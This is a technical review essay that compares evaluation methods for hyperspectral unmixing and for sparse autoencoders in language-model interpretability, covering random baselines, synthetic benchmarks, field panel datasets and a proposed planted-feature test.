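| Purest pixels | (0.18, 0.26, 0.42) | (0.12, 0.14, 0.48) | 0%, 50%, 100% |

Both reproduce all three pixels exactly, and there are many more solutions. If T is an invertible matrix whose columns each sum to 1, then

EA = (ET)(T⁻¹A),

so the endmembers ET and the abundances T⁻¹A give the same pixels as E and A. The new abundances still sum to 1, and the solution is valid as long as they and the new spectra are non-negative.

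If an analyst picks the purest pixels as endmembers, the second row of the table becomes the reference. A vertex search then scores perfectly, while a method that finds the true materials has a root-mean-square error of 16 percentage points. The pure-pixel assumption is enough to make a factorization unique, as Vila and colleagues note, but here that factorization is wrong. This may partly explain why methods that stay close to real pixels did well in the comparison by Garrett and colleagues.

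Cerra, Pato and colleagues (2021) write in *DLR HySU* that the Urban, Jasper Ridge and Samson images have no ground truth. Nobody took measurements on site or validated the mixture in any pixel, and the images contain several materials besides the few broad classes in the labels. Researchers therefore usually compare their results with other researchers' results from different algorithms. In response, Cerra's group at the German Aerospace Center laid out targets of measured size and photographed them from the air.

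### Reconstruction error as a substitute

Some researchers do without a reference map. Tang and Qi (2026) had no true abundances for Urban or for an image of Washington, D.C., so they ranked six methods by reconstruction error and by the spectral angle between the pixels and their reconstructions. They also compared the abundance maps by eye with high-resolution Google Earth images. On Urban, their own method had a reconstruction error of 0.013, compared with 0.068 for constrained least squares, and its maps seemed to separate roofs and roads better.

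No unmixing algorithm produced the pictures, so they are independent evidence, but they can't show whether a pixel is 30% or 40% roof. The reconstruction error is weaker evidence. Tang and Qi's method includes a neural network that turns abundances back into spectra, and training reduces the difference between those spectra and the image. Constrained least squares with four endmembers has only three free numbers per pixel to match 162 bands. A network that learns its own way of mixing has much more freedom, so it can fit the pixels better even if its abundances are worse.

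Their simulated scenes, for which they knew the abundances, show why this matters. A neural network called NN-LM had the second-lowest reconstruction error on Urban. On a simulated linear mixture with moderate noise, the angle between its estimated abundances and the true ones was almost eight times as large as for constrained least squares. On nonlinear mixtures with the same noise, NN-LM was more accurate than constrained least squares. We can't tell from the reconstruction error on Urban which case applies there.

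A method can even have the lowest reconstruction error without finding any real materials. Under the linear model, every pixel reconstructed from r endmembers lies in a flat space of r − 1 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the flat space of that dimension with the smallest total squared error, so no set of r endmembers can do better. Every simplex in that space that is large enough to enclose the projected pixels has this minimum error, whether or not its corners are the spectra of real materials.

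### Labels that language models write and grade

Explained variance, the usual reconstruction score for SAEs, has the same weakness. Training minimizes the squared error that this score measures. Papers also report the number of active atoms, but in a TopK SAE the researcher chooses that number. Neither score compares the atoms with anything outside the SAE.

Automated labelling is meant to show whether atoms correspond to recognizable concepts. Much as in the test by O'Neill and colleagues, a language model describes an atom from the texts that activate it most strongly, and a language model then makes predictions from the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of the prediction task:

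- In detection, the language model picks out the texts that activate the atom.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the atom.
- In simulation, it predicts how active the atom is at each word, which costs more to compute.

For detection and fuzzing, the score is often the AUC, the probability that the grader ranks a correct example above an incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

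A high score means a short description predicts when the atom is active. But the examples and the correct answers all come from the atom's own activations, so the score doesn't test whether the network uses the concept, or even whether it has learned anything.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested this by training TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings that turn each token into a vector, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings, and in a third they used the weights from before training began. As a control, they ran the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred.

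Llama 3.1 70B described and graded 100 atoms from each SAE. For the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random networks often had similar reconstruction scores too. For the smallest models, the random networks had clearly lower labelling scores than the trained ones.

The control helps to explain the result. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and this is enough for an SAE to find an atom for a single word. If the input is a sum of sparse features, Df, a random matrix R turns it into

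R(Df) = (RD)f,

which has the same features at the same strengths in new directions. A nonlinear network does more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks can preserve sparse structure or even increase it.

The atoms themselves differed between the trained and random networks. In an SAE for an untrained network, one atom's three strongest examples all activated it on the word "trainers", and the language model described the atom as nouns for people who train others, units of measurement, and certain abbreviations. Heap and colleagues measured how varied each atom's tokens were by calculating the entropy of its activation over tokens. This entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight tokens contribute equally. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some atoms had both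 high entropy and good labelling scores. The random networks' atoms had lower entropy, and the ones that responded to more varied tokens tended to have worse labelling scores.

Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One reply argued that single-token atoms are the easiest to label, because "activates on this word" is an easy prediction. Others pointed out that Anthropic had already trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights in 2023. Many of its atoms were single-token, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the tokens alone do. One commenter agreed with the researcher Leo Gao, who blamed the evaluation methods and expected SAE features from random networks to be qualitatively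 much worse.

The disagreement here is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from a trained network than from a random one, but they object to using the average labelling score as evidence of this.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One baseline has frozen random atoms, so only the encoder can learn. Another has a frozen random encoder and learns the atoms and the activation threshold. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, each atom can turn during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

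In the table, "probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept from the single best atom or the best five atoms. Guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures how well a change to the code alters one fact about a city without altering others.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
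| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Labelling accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores can't establish that features are meaningful. The scores are close, but the paper's main comparison takes the best baseline for each score separately, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. In tests across several layers, models and SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

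The atoms in the soft-frozen baseline are also not purely random, because training can move them toward features. Let r be an atom's starting direction and y any feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The atom 0.8r + 0.6y has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to r, which satisfies the constraint, and 0.6 to y. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in this layer's 2,304 dimensions, so training can bring any atom about this close to almost any feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a constrained atom has practically no chance of matching a given feature's direction exactly, but an atom can be useful without an exact match.

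Their other results fit this explanation. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. With the same kind of random atoms completely frozen, it was 0.562, so learned directions seem to matter for editing. Probing with one atom showed no such trend, with scores of 0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669 in the same four settings.

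Labelling and probing scores depend on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for them. Only about 30% of its atoms had a labelling accuracy above 0.7, so labelling does detect some learning in the encoder. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy of 0.638 probably comes in part from the size of the dictionary, because probing uses the best atom for each concept. A random direction in this layer typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to any given feature, but the closest of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09.

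Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. Their baselines would help researchers evaluate new designs, because a score that beats them by a wide margin is more informative than the same score alone.

Agreement between training runs also needs a random baseline. If each atom is scored by its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, two unrelated random dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions score about 0.13, not zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares stability scores with such baselines and finds that, with limited computation, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the random value.

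Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin repeated the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared the scores with the truth on synthetic SAEs, and checked whether the scores could distinguish stages of training. Chanin recommends dropping two tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. Liu and Han appear to have used the first kind of test when they deleted the atoms for one category and compared the effects on different classifiers, so their comparison of ICA with SAEs on that test deserves less weight. A version of probing was the most reliable test, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of the same SAE design.

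### Against simple probes

A practical task can provide a reference that doesn't come from the SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each, they trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 atoms whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the model's activations directly.

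With enough methods and settings to choose from, an SAE classifier could score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task and then applies it to new test data. They compared the test scores with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

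They had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a few concept-like atoms should be harder to overfit. They tried training sets as small as two examples and classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, but found no meaningful average improvement. With some training labels flipped, the SAE classifiers also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, the SAE classifiers often did worse.

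This evidence is more independent than a labelling score, but it addresses a narrower question. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. Even a perfect dictionary could therefore do worse than logistic regression, which can fit the best direction for the task. The results show that the SAEs weren't a better starting point for these classifiers, but not that the atoms are wrong. They also don't test whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether SAEs are useful for other tasks.

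One such task is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. The paper *AxBench* found that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. A reply to that paper argued that SAEs can outperform the baselines, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous page about interpretability hosted at Stanford.

### References that depend on the method

Both fields have scored methods against references that those methods, or similar ones, helped produce. Researchers have scored unmixing algorithms against a map computed by constrained least squares, and SAEs on the reconstruction error they were trained to reduce and on descriptions that a language model wrote from their atoms' activations.

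Scoring against a computed map can penalize a correct answer, as it does when a method recognizes dry grass, whereas SAE scores mainly risk failing to penalize an incorrect or trivial one. For example, real features might score well on automated labelling, but so might atoms for single words in an untrained network. Random baselines can expose this problem with SAE scores. They wouldn't help much with computed maps, because a random map would score badly against the computed map even if the computed map was wrong.

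The comparison is also limited because materials exist outside the image. In October 1995, someone could have surveyed the Urban scene on the ground and corrected the map. A language model described one atom from the largest trained Pythia model as nouns and phrases about economic concepts, development and business. In its three strongest examples, the atom activated on the word "Development" in "Economic Development", which was part of the name of a fund, an authority and a corporation. More examples could show whether the description fits the atom, but researchers have no equivalent ground survey to establish whether the network has a feature for economic development. To get closer to an answer, they have to intervene on the network or work with features that they planted themselves.

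## Mixtures of known composition

To make a scene with known contents, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) laid 25 square panels on a field of short grass at its site in Oberpfaffenhofen. Each of the five materials (bitumen, red-painted metal, and blue, red and green fabric) came in five sizes, from 3 metres wide down to 0.25. The researchers measured every panel, recorded the materials' spectra on the ground, and imaged the field from an aircraft with a spectrometer whose pixels were 0.7 metres wide. A 3-metre panel has the area of about 18 pixels, so some pixels contain only that panel's material. A 0.25-metre panel covers about an eighth of one pixel.

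Nobody knows exactly how the panels' edges fell across the pixels, so the true abundances in individual pixels are unknown. But the researchers do know each panel's area. To test a method, they add up its estimated abundances of the panel's material in the surrounding pixels, multiply by the area of a pixel (0.49 square metres), and compare the result with the panel's true area. Suppose a 0.25-metre square panel touches four pixels, and a method estimates its shares as 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The estimated area is 0.14 × 0.49 = 0.069 square metres, 10% more than the true 0.0625. The test can't detect errors that cancel across pixels, because swapping the shares among the four pixels would give the same area.

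### One step at a time

DLR designed the dataset to test methods for counting materials, extracting endmembers and estimating abundances. Because researchers know the correct result of each step, they can use it as the input to the next. They can give an extraction method the true number of materials (six, including the grass) and an abundance method the true spectra, so any error comes from the step being tested.

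In the first results, from 2021, HySime overestimated the number of materials in the parts of the image that contain only these six, and its error was larger for smaller parts. HFC's estimates were steadier in those parts, but it probably overestimated the number in the full image.

For extraction, VCA and N-FINDR did best on the large panels. SISAL did only slightly better than they did on the small panels, even though those have no pure pixels. This is probably because a half-metre panel can't fill a 0.7-metre pixel, so nearly every pixel in this part of the scene contains some grass. Almost no pixels then lie on the side of the simplex where the grass fraction is zero, so the smallest simplex that encloses the data is too small.

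Abundance estimates from non-negative least squares had an average area error of about 4% for the 3-metre panels and 20% for the 0.25-metre ones. Adding the sum-to-one constraint reduced the average error for every size except the smallest, where the constrained method failed on green fabric, which resembles grass. Errors for the smallest panels rose sharply when the researchers used spectra measured on the ground instead of spectra taken from the image.

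In July 2026, Cerra, Pato and Carmona returned to the abundance step in *Abundance Estimation Methods in Spectral Unmixing for Real Data*. They made the task harder by adding noise, and by adding 12 spectra of irrelevant materials, such as asphalt and trees, to the library of six. The table gives the average error without the added noise, as a percentage of the true area.

| | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
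|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, 6 spectra | 3.4 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 21.3 | 25.2 |
| The same, abundances limited to 128 levels | 3.7 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Fully constrained, 18 spectra | 3.9 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 59.4 |
| The same, at most 1 spectrum per pixel | 5.0 | 11.3 | 41.0 | 98.0 | 100 |
| The same, at most 6 spectra per pixel | 4.3 | 6.8 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 37.2 |

The first two rows use a smaller library than the others, so we can't tell from them whether the sum-to-one constraint helps. Cerra and colleagues attribute the 59.4% to that constraint, because it becomes more restrictive when several materials share a pixel. Any error in abundance also has a larger relative effect on small panels. An error of 5 percentage points changes the estimated area of a pure pixel by 5%, but that of a 0.25-metre panel by 39%.

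Allowing one spectrum per pixel turns unmixing into classification, and the method misses the smallest panels because grass covers most of every pixel they touch. Allowing six reduces the average error over all sizes from 20.3% to 15.9%. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the smallest panels, and there are only five of them. Their error also doesn't fall steadily as the limit rises. It is 75% with three spectra, 82% with four and 67% with five. So there is little evidence that six is a good limit in general. With no limit, the method used about five spectra per pixel even though most pixels are pure, so most of those spectra must have been fitting noise or small variations in the materials.

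With noise added to give a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels or less, every method had large errors, especially on the small panels. At 25 decibels, the methods were about equally accurate. Bitumen was the hardest material at low signal-to-noise ratios because its spectrum is almost flat.

### Printed squares and movable lamps

Laboratory scenes can provide a known abundance for every spectrum, which field scenes can't. Zhao and colleagues made 36 mixtures and recorded more than 130,000 pixels in 256 bands. Ten of the mixtures are printed checkerboards of magenta, yellow and cyan squares about 0.2 millimetres wide, so each 0.86-millimetre pixel averages 18 or more squares. This is probably as close as a physical scene can get to the linear mixing model. Given the pure spectra, fully constrained least squares had abundance errors between 0.016 and 0.080. In the worst case, it estimated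 60% magenta when the true value was 50%.

These boards can't be used to test endmember extraction. Every pixel on a board has nearly the same composition, so the data contain almost no information about the spectra of the individual inks. When Zhao and colleagues ran five algorithms on one board at a time, the spectra they extracted were all off from the true ink spectra by angles of 10° to 21°.

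In another scene, they stood a plastic board beside the printed squares to test double reflections. They added the board's spectrum to the endmembers, and after unmixing they rescaled the three colours to sum to 1. The average error over the five mixtures was 0.19 for fully constrained least squares, 0.10 without the sum-to-one constraint, and 0.08 for the bilinear model. Most of the improvement came from dropping the constraint rather than modelling double reflections. The remaining mixtures are of coloured sand and, like the weighed clays, test nonlinear mixing.

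Haijen, Koirala and colleagues deliberately varied the lighting in *A Benchmark Linear Unmixing Dataset with Spectral Variability and Ground Truth* (2025). They printed 42 squares, most of them divided into quarters of red, blue, yellow or black, and recorded each square with the lamps at seven heights. They averaged the central pixels of the square in each recording, which gave 294 spectra, and left out those with black because black reflects too little light. The table shows the average angle between the true and estimated endmembers.

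| | With pure spectra | Brightness removed | Brightness removed, no pure spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCA | 0.4° | 0.9° | 5.8° |
| SISAL | 52.3° | 1.3° | 2.5° |

They removed brightness by dividing each spectrum x by v·x, where v is a fixed vector. For example, if v = (1, 1, 1), the spectra of normally lit soil (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and half-lit soil (0.1, 0.15, 0.2) both become (0.22, 0.33, 0.44). Without this step, the data form a cone with its tip at zero, and a method that looks for a small simplex fails badly. VCA already includes such a step. The last column is the direct test on real measurements that DLR HySU couldn't provide. The test is possible here because the mixtures are spread widely enough for an enclosing simplex to work.

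To test abundance estimates, Haijen and colleagues took the endmembers from three different lamp heights, to imitate a library whose spectra have inconsistent brightness. The extended model, with a brightness factor for every material in every pixel, reconstructed the spectra to within 0.003°, but its abundance error was 0.237. Guessing one third of each colour every time would give about the same error, 0.24. Their own two-step model, which corrects exactly this inconsistency in brightness, reconstructed the spectra only to within 1.15° but had an abundance error of 0.067. When they took the endmembers from SISAL instead, one version of the two-step model had an error of 0.129, no better than the simple scaled model, and another had an error of 0.101.

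The Checkerboard has known abundances and changing light, but every spectrum averages 400 pixels of printed paper, so the data have little noise and only one kind of surface. DLR HySU has real outdoor light and a real atmosphere, but it provides only panel totals and has a plain background.

### Features that researchers planted

With neural networks, researchers can control the text, the activations or the network itself. The newest approach is to build the network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a language model that is interpretable by design, so that its known units can serve as the reference for testing how well a method recovers features. Unlike toy models, it works with natural language. However, a method that recovers the clean units of such a model could still fail on an ordinary one. InterpBench, an older and related approach, consists of partly synthetic transformers with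 known circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation, but it doesn't apply directly to SAEs.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* controls the text instead. Each true concept is a word in a particular position, such as "actor" as the subject, so researchers know which concepts each sentence contains. TopK SAEs reconstructed the sentence vectors well, but their atoms were less accurate than those of SAEs given the labels at distinguishing sentences with a concept from sentences without it. The test uses real models, but researchers know only whether a concept is present, not its direction.

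*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic activations built from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. The most frequent features are active in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, the arrangement that causes absorption. The SAEs have 4,096 atoms, because an SAE for a real model probably also has fewer atoms than the model has features.

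In May 2026, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these data. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If every atom were 38° off, the average would be 0.79. In the original experiments, the best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, whose atoms detected the planted features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression with access to the labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained more information than the SAEs extracted.

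SAEs based on matching pursuit reconstructed their inputs best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The SAEs' flexible encoder could exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Replacing an SAE's encoder with a solver during training therefore calls for caution, since the wrong atoms can give a better fit.

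Korznikov and colleagues found a wider gap between fit and recovery with 3,200 features, 20 active at a time, in 100 dimensions. Three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one setting, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, so the data in that setting contained enough information to recover the features, and the other designs failed to use it.

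Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs fail even when the assumption holds, but can't show how much more an SAE loses on real activations, where it may not hold. Part of the failure comes from having only one atom for every four features, which rewards mixing features, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this shortage part of the problem that a good method should solve.

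How often features occur matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that a synthetic test in which all features are equally frequent doesn't measure the recovery of rare linguistic features. Those features would be the counterpart of the smallest panels.

Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on collages, which lie between synthetic and real data. Each collage combines four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and a real vision network turns it into an activation vector. Each object's score is the accuracy of the single atom that best detects it. Archetypal SAEs scored about 0.95 to 0.96 and ordinary ones 0.80 to 0.83. An atom that is never active would be right 80% of the time with a set of 20 objects and 56% with a set of 9, so the ordinary SAEs did worse than their scores suggest.

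The benchmark also resembles a hyperspectral scene more than a superposed layer. The dictionary has as many atoms as there are objects, far fewer than the network has dimensions. Every picture contains four objects, so the object counts add up to a fixed total, as abundances do. A method that builds its atoms from averages of the data may benefit from both properties.

### Do planted features predict real results?

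Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that their benchmark shares with SAEs on real language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well at detecting concepts despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
- More active atoms mean fewer missed cases and more false alarms.
- JumpReLU SAEs and a common variant of TopK perform about equally well.

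This agreement is encouraging because it shows that the synthetic data are realistic in these respects. However, researchers had reported all five patterns before the benchmark existed, so the agreement is not a successful forecast. A harder test would be whether the benchmark ranks new designs correctly before anyone has tried them on a language model.

Small differences between designs are hard to check because there is no reliable ranking on real models to compare with. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs.

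The planted features can at least show which real-world scores to distrust. On the synthetic SAEs, scores from using 16 atoms to probe for combinations of features had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.87 with true recovery. When the probes targeted single features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, so the scores couldn't separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Chanin also included a perfect dictionary with perfect codes. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal, one of the two tests that Chanin recommends dropping.

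### Removing a direction

Networks allow a kind of test that remote sensing lacks. An analyst can't take the soil out of a recorded pixel and watch what changes, because nothing is computed from the pixel except the analyst's own estimates. In a network, the later layers compute the output from the activation vector. A researcher can remove a direction w of length 1 by replacing h with

h − (w·h)w,

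or add a multiple of w, and measure the effect on the output.

When features are superposed, removing one feature's direction also removes part of any other feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it. If feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8), removing the first direction turns an activation that contains only feature 2 into (0, 0.8). Subtracting an atom's contribution (its strength times its direction) avoids this, provided the SAE has estimated the strength correctly.

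An effect also has to be compared with a random baseline. When Levinson pushed activations between the corners of possible belief simplices, random groups of atoms scored about as well as most real groups.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) includes such a control. Removing a probe's direction from one layer of a language model changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features closest to that direction, out of 16,384, changed it on 6.8%. Removing 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and important according to the model's gradients changed it on 12.1%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. Selecting features by geometric closeness therefore worked far better than chance but reproduced only about a third of the effect of removing the probe's direction. The selection that also used gradients had an advantage, because a gradient already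 estimates how much the output would change.

Another September 2026 paper, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found almost no relationship between how well SAE features matched a model's activations and how much removing them affected the output. The correlation between scoring above the median on one measure and scoring above it on the other was 0.08. One explanation it gives is redundancy, where the network carries the same information along two paths and uses both, so removing either one has little effect.

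### When a matched atom does nothing

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared geometric recovery with causal effect in a toy model of the kind Elhage and colleagues studied. The model had 32 features and 8 dimensions. It represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the model's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if at least one atom had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with the feature's direction.

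The audit then presented each feature alone, set the matched atom's entry in the code to zero, and passed the reconstruction through the rest of the toy model. It divided the fall in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. In the better SAE, with four active atoms, the median ratio was 134. For two of the 22 recovered features, zeroing the entry had no effect because the matched atom was never active when the feature was present. This happened even though each atom matched its feature with a similarity above 0.999.

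This happened because superposition had placed features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE represented both with a single atom along feature 1. The atom's similarity to feature 8 was −0.9997, which counts as a match because the score ignores the sign. A ReLU encoder passes only positive values, so the atom was active for feature 1 but not for feature 8, and could not be used to detect feature 8. It still worked very well for steering feature 8, because pushing the activation backwards along the atom raised that feature's output 310 times as much as the others.

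This is partly due to the sign-blind score. A signed cosine would have shown that feature 8 had no atom of its own. Bal found a second cause in a weaker SAE with 13 active atoms, where an atom can point in the right direction but not be selected as one of the 13. A signed cosine wouldn't reveal that. Checking whether the atom is ever active when the feature is present would catch both problems and take almost no work.

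The audit's abstract describes up to 77% of features that pass the recovery threshold as inert, but this figure needs correcting. It comes from the first run of the weaker SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best-matching atoms were never active, but the text identifies only one of those 17 as above the threshold. In a later run with stricter control of numerical errors, 3 of 18 recovered features (17%) were inert.

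Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, using eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Only seven concepts had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those seven atoms was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert atoms among matches could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. The low number of matches may matter more than the inert atom, though eight prompts on each side give only a rough estimate of a concept's direction.

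In the toy model, "inert" describes the SAE's atom; the network itself used both features. In a real network, an SAE may recover a direction, and its atom may be active at the right times, even though no later layer uses that direction. Only intervening on the network can reveal this.

### A proposal for a staged test

The following design is a proposal, not an existing benchmark. It would provide mixtures of known composition in a language model, as the panels did in the field of grass.

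Researchers would take an existing model and choose perhaps 100 random unit vectors. While continuing to train the model on ordinary text, they would add these vectors to the residual stream at one middle layer and record the position and strength of each addition. Half the vectors would each predict an invented word that appears soon afterwards and that nothing else in the text predicts, so the model would have a reason to learn to read them. The other half would appear at random positions and predict nothing.

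Frequency would play the part of panel size. The commonest planted features might appear once in 1,000 tokens and the rarest once in 10 million, which gives 100,000 and 10 examples in a sample of 100 million. Some features would appear independently, and others only with a particular companion. The test would have four stages, each with the correct answers to the earlier ones supplied where it needs them:

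1. **Counting.** Nobody knows how many features the model had already, so the total can't be scored. Researchers can record how many planted features gain an atom of their own as the dictionary grows.
2. **Directions.** They compare each planted vector with its closest atom, keeping the sign, and do the same for random vectors that they never planted.
3. **Strengths.** They put the true vectors into the dictionary and compare the estimated strengths with the recorded ones, both position by position and in total.
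4. **Use.** They subtract each recovered atom's contribution and measure the probability of the invented word. It should fall for the useful features, while removing the useless ones should change little.

Geometric scores alone should rate the useful and useless features about equally, so the fourth stage would show what intervention adds. Researchers could also repeat the test a few layers later. By then the model may have changed how the planted information is represented, so its direction would be unknown, but researchers would still know when it was present and what it should affect. This is like knowing a panel's area but not its share of each pixel.

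A random, straight direction may be easier to recover than a feature the model has developed, so failing to recover it would be more informative than succeeding. Similarly, a method that can't find red fabric on grass is unlikely to map a forest. The first three stages require no further training of the language model because researchers can add the vectors to activations they have already recorded. The fourth requires a model that has learned to use the vectors.
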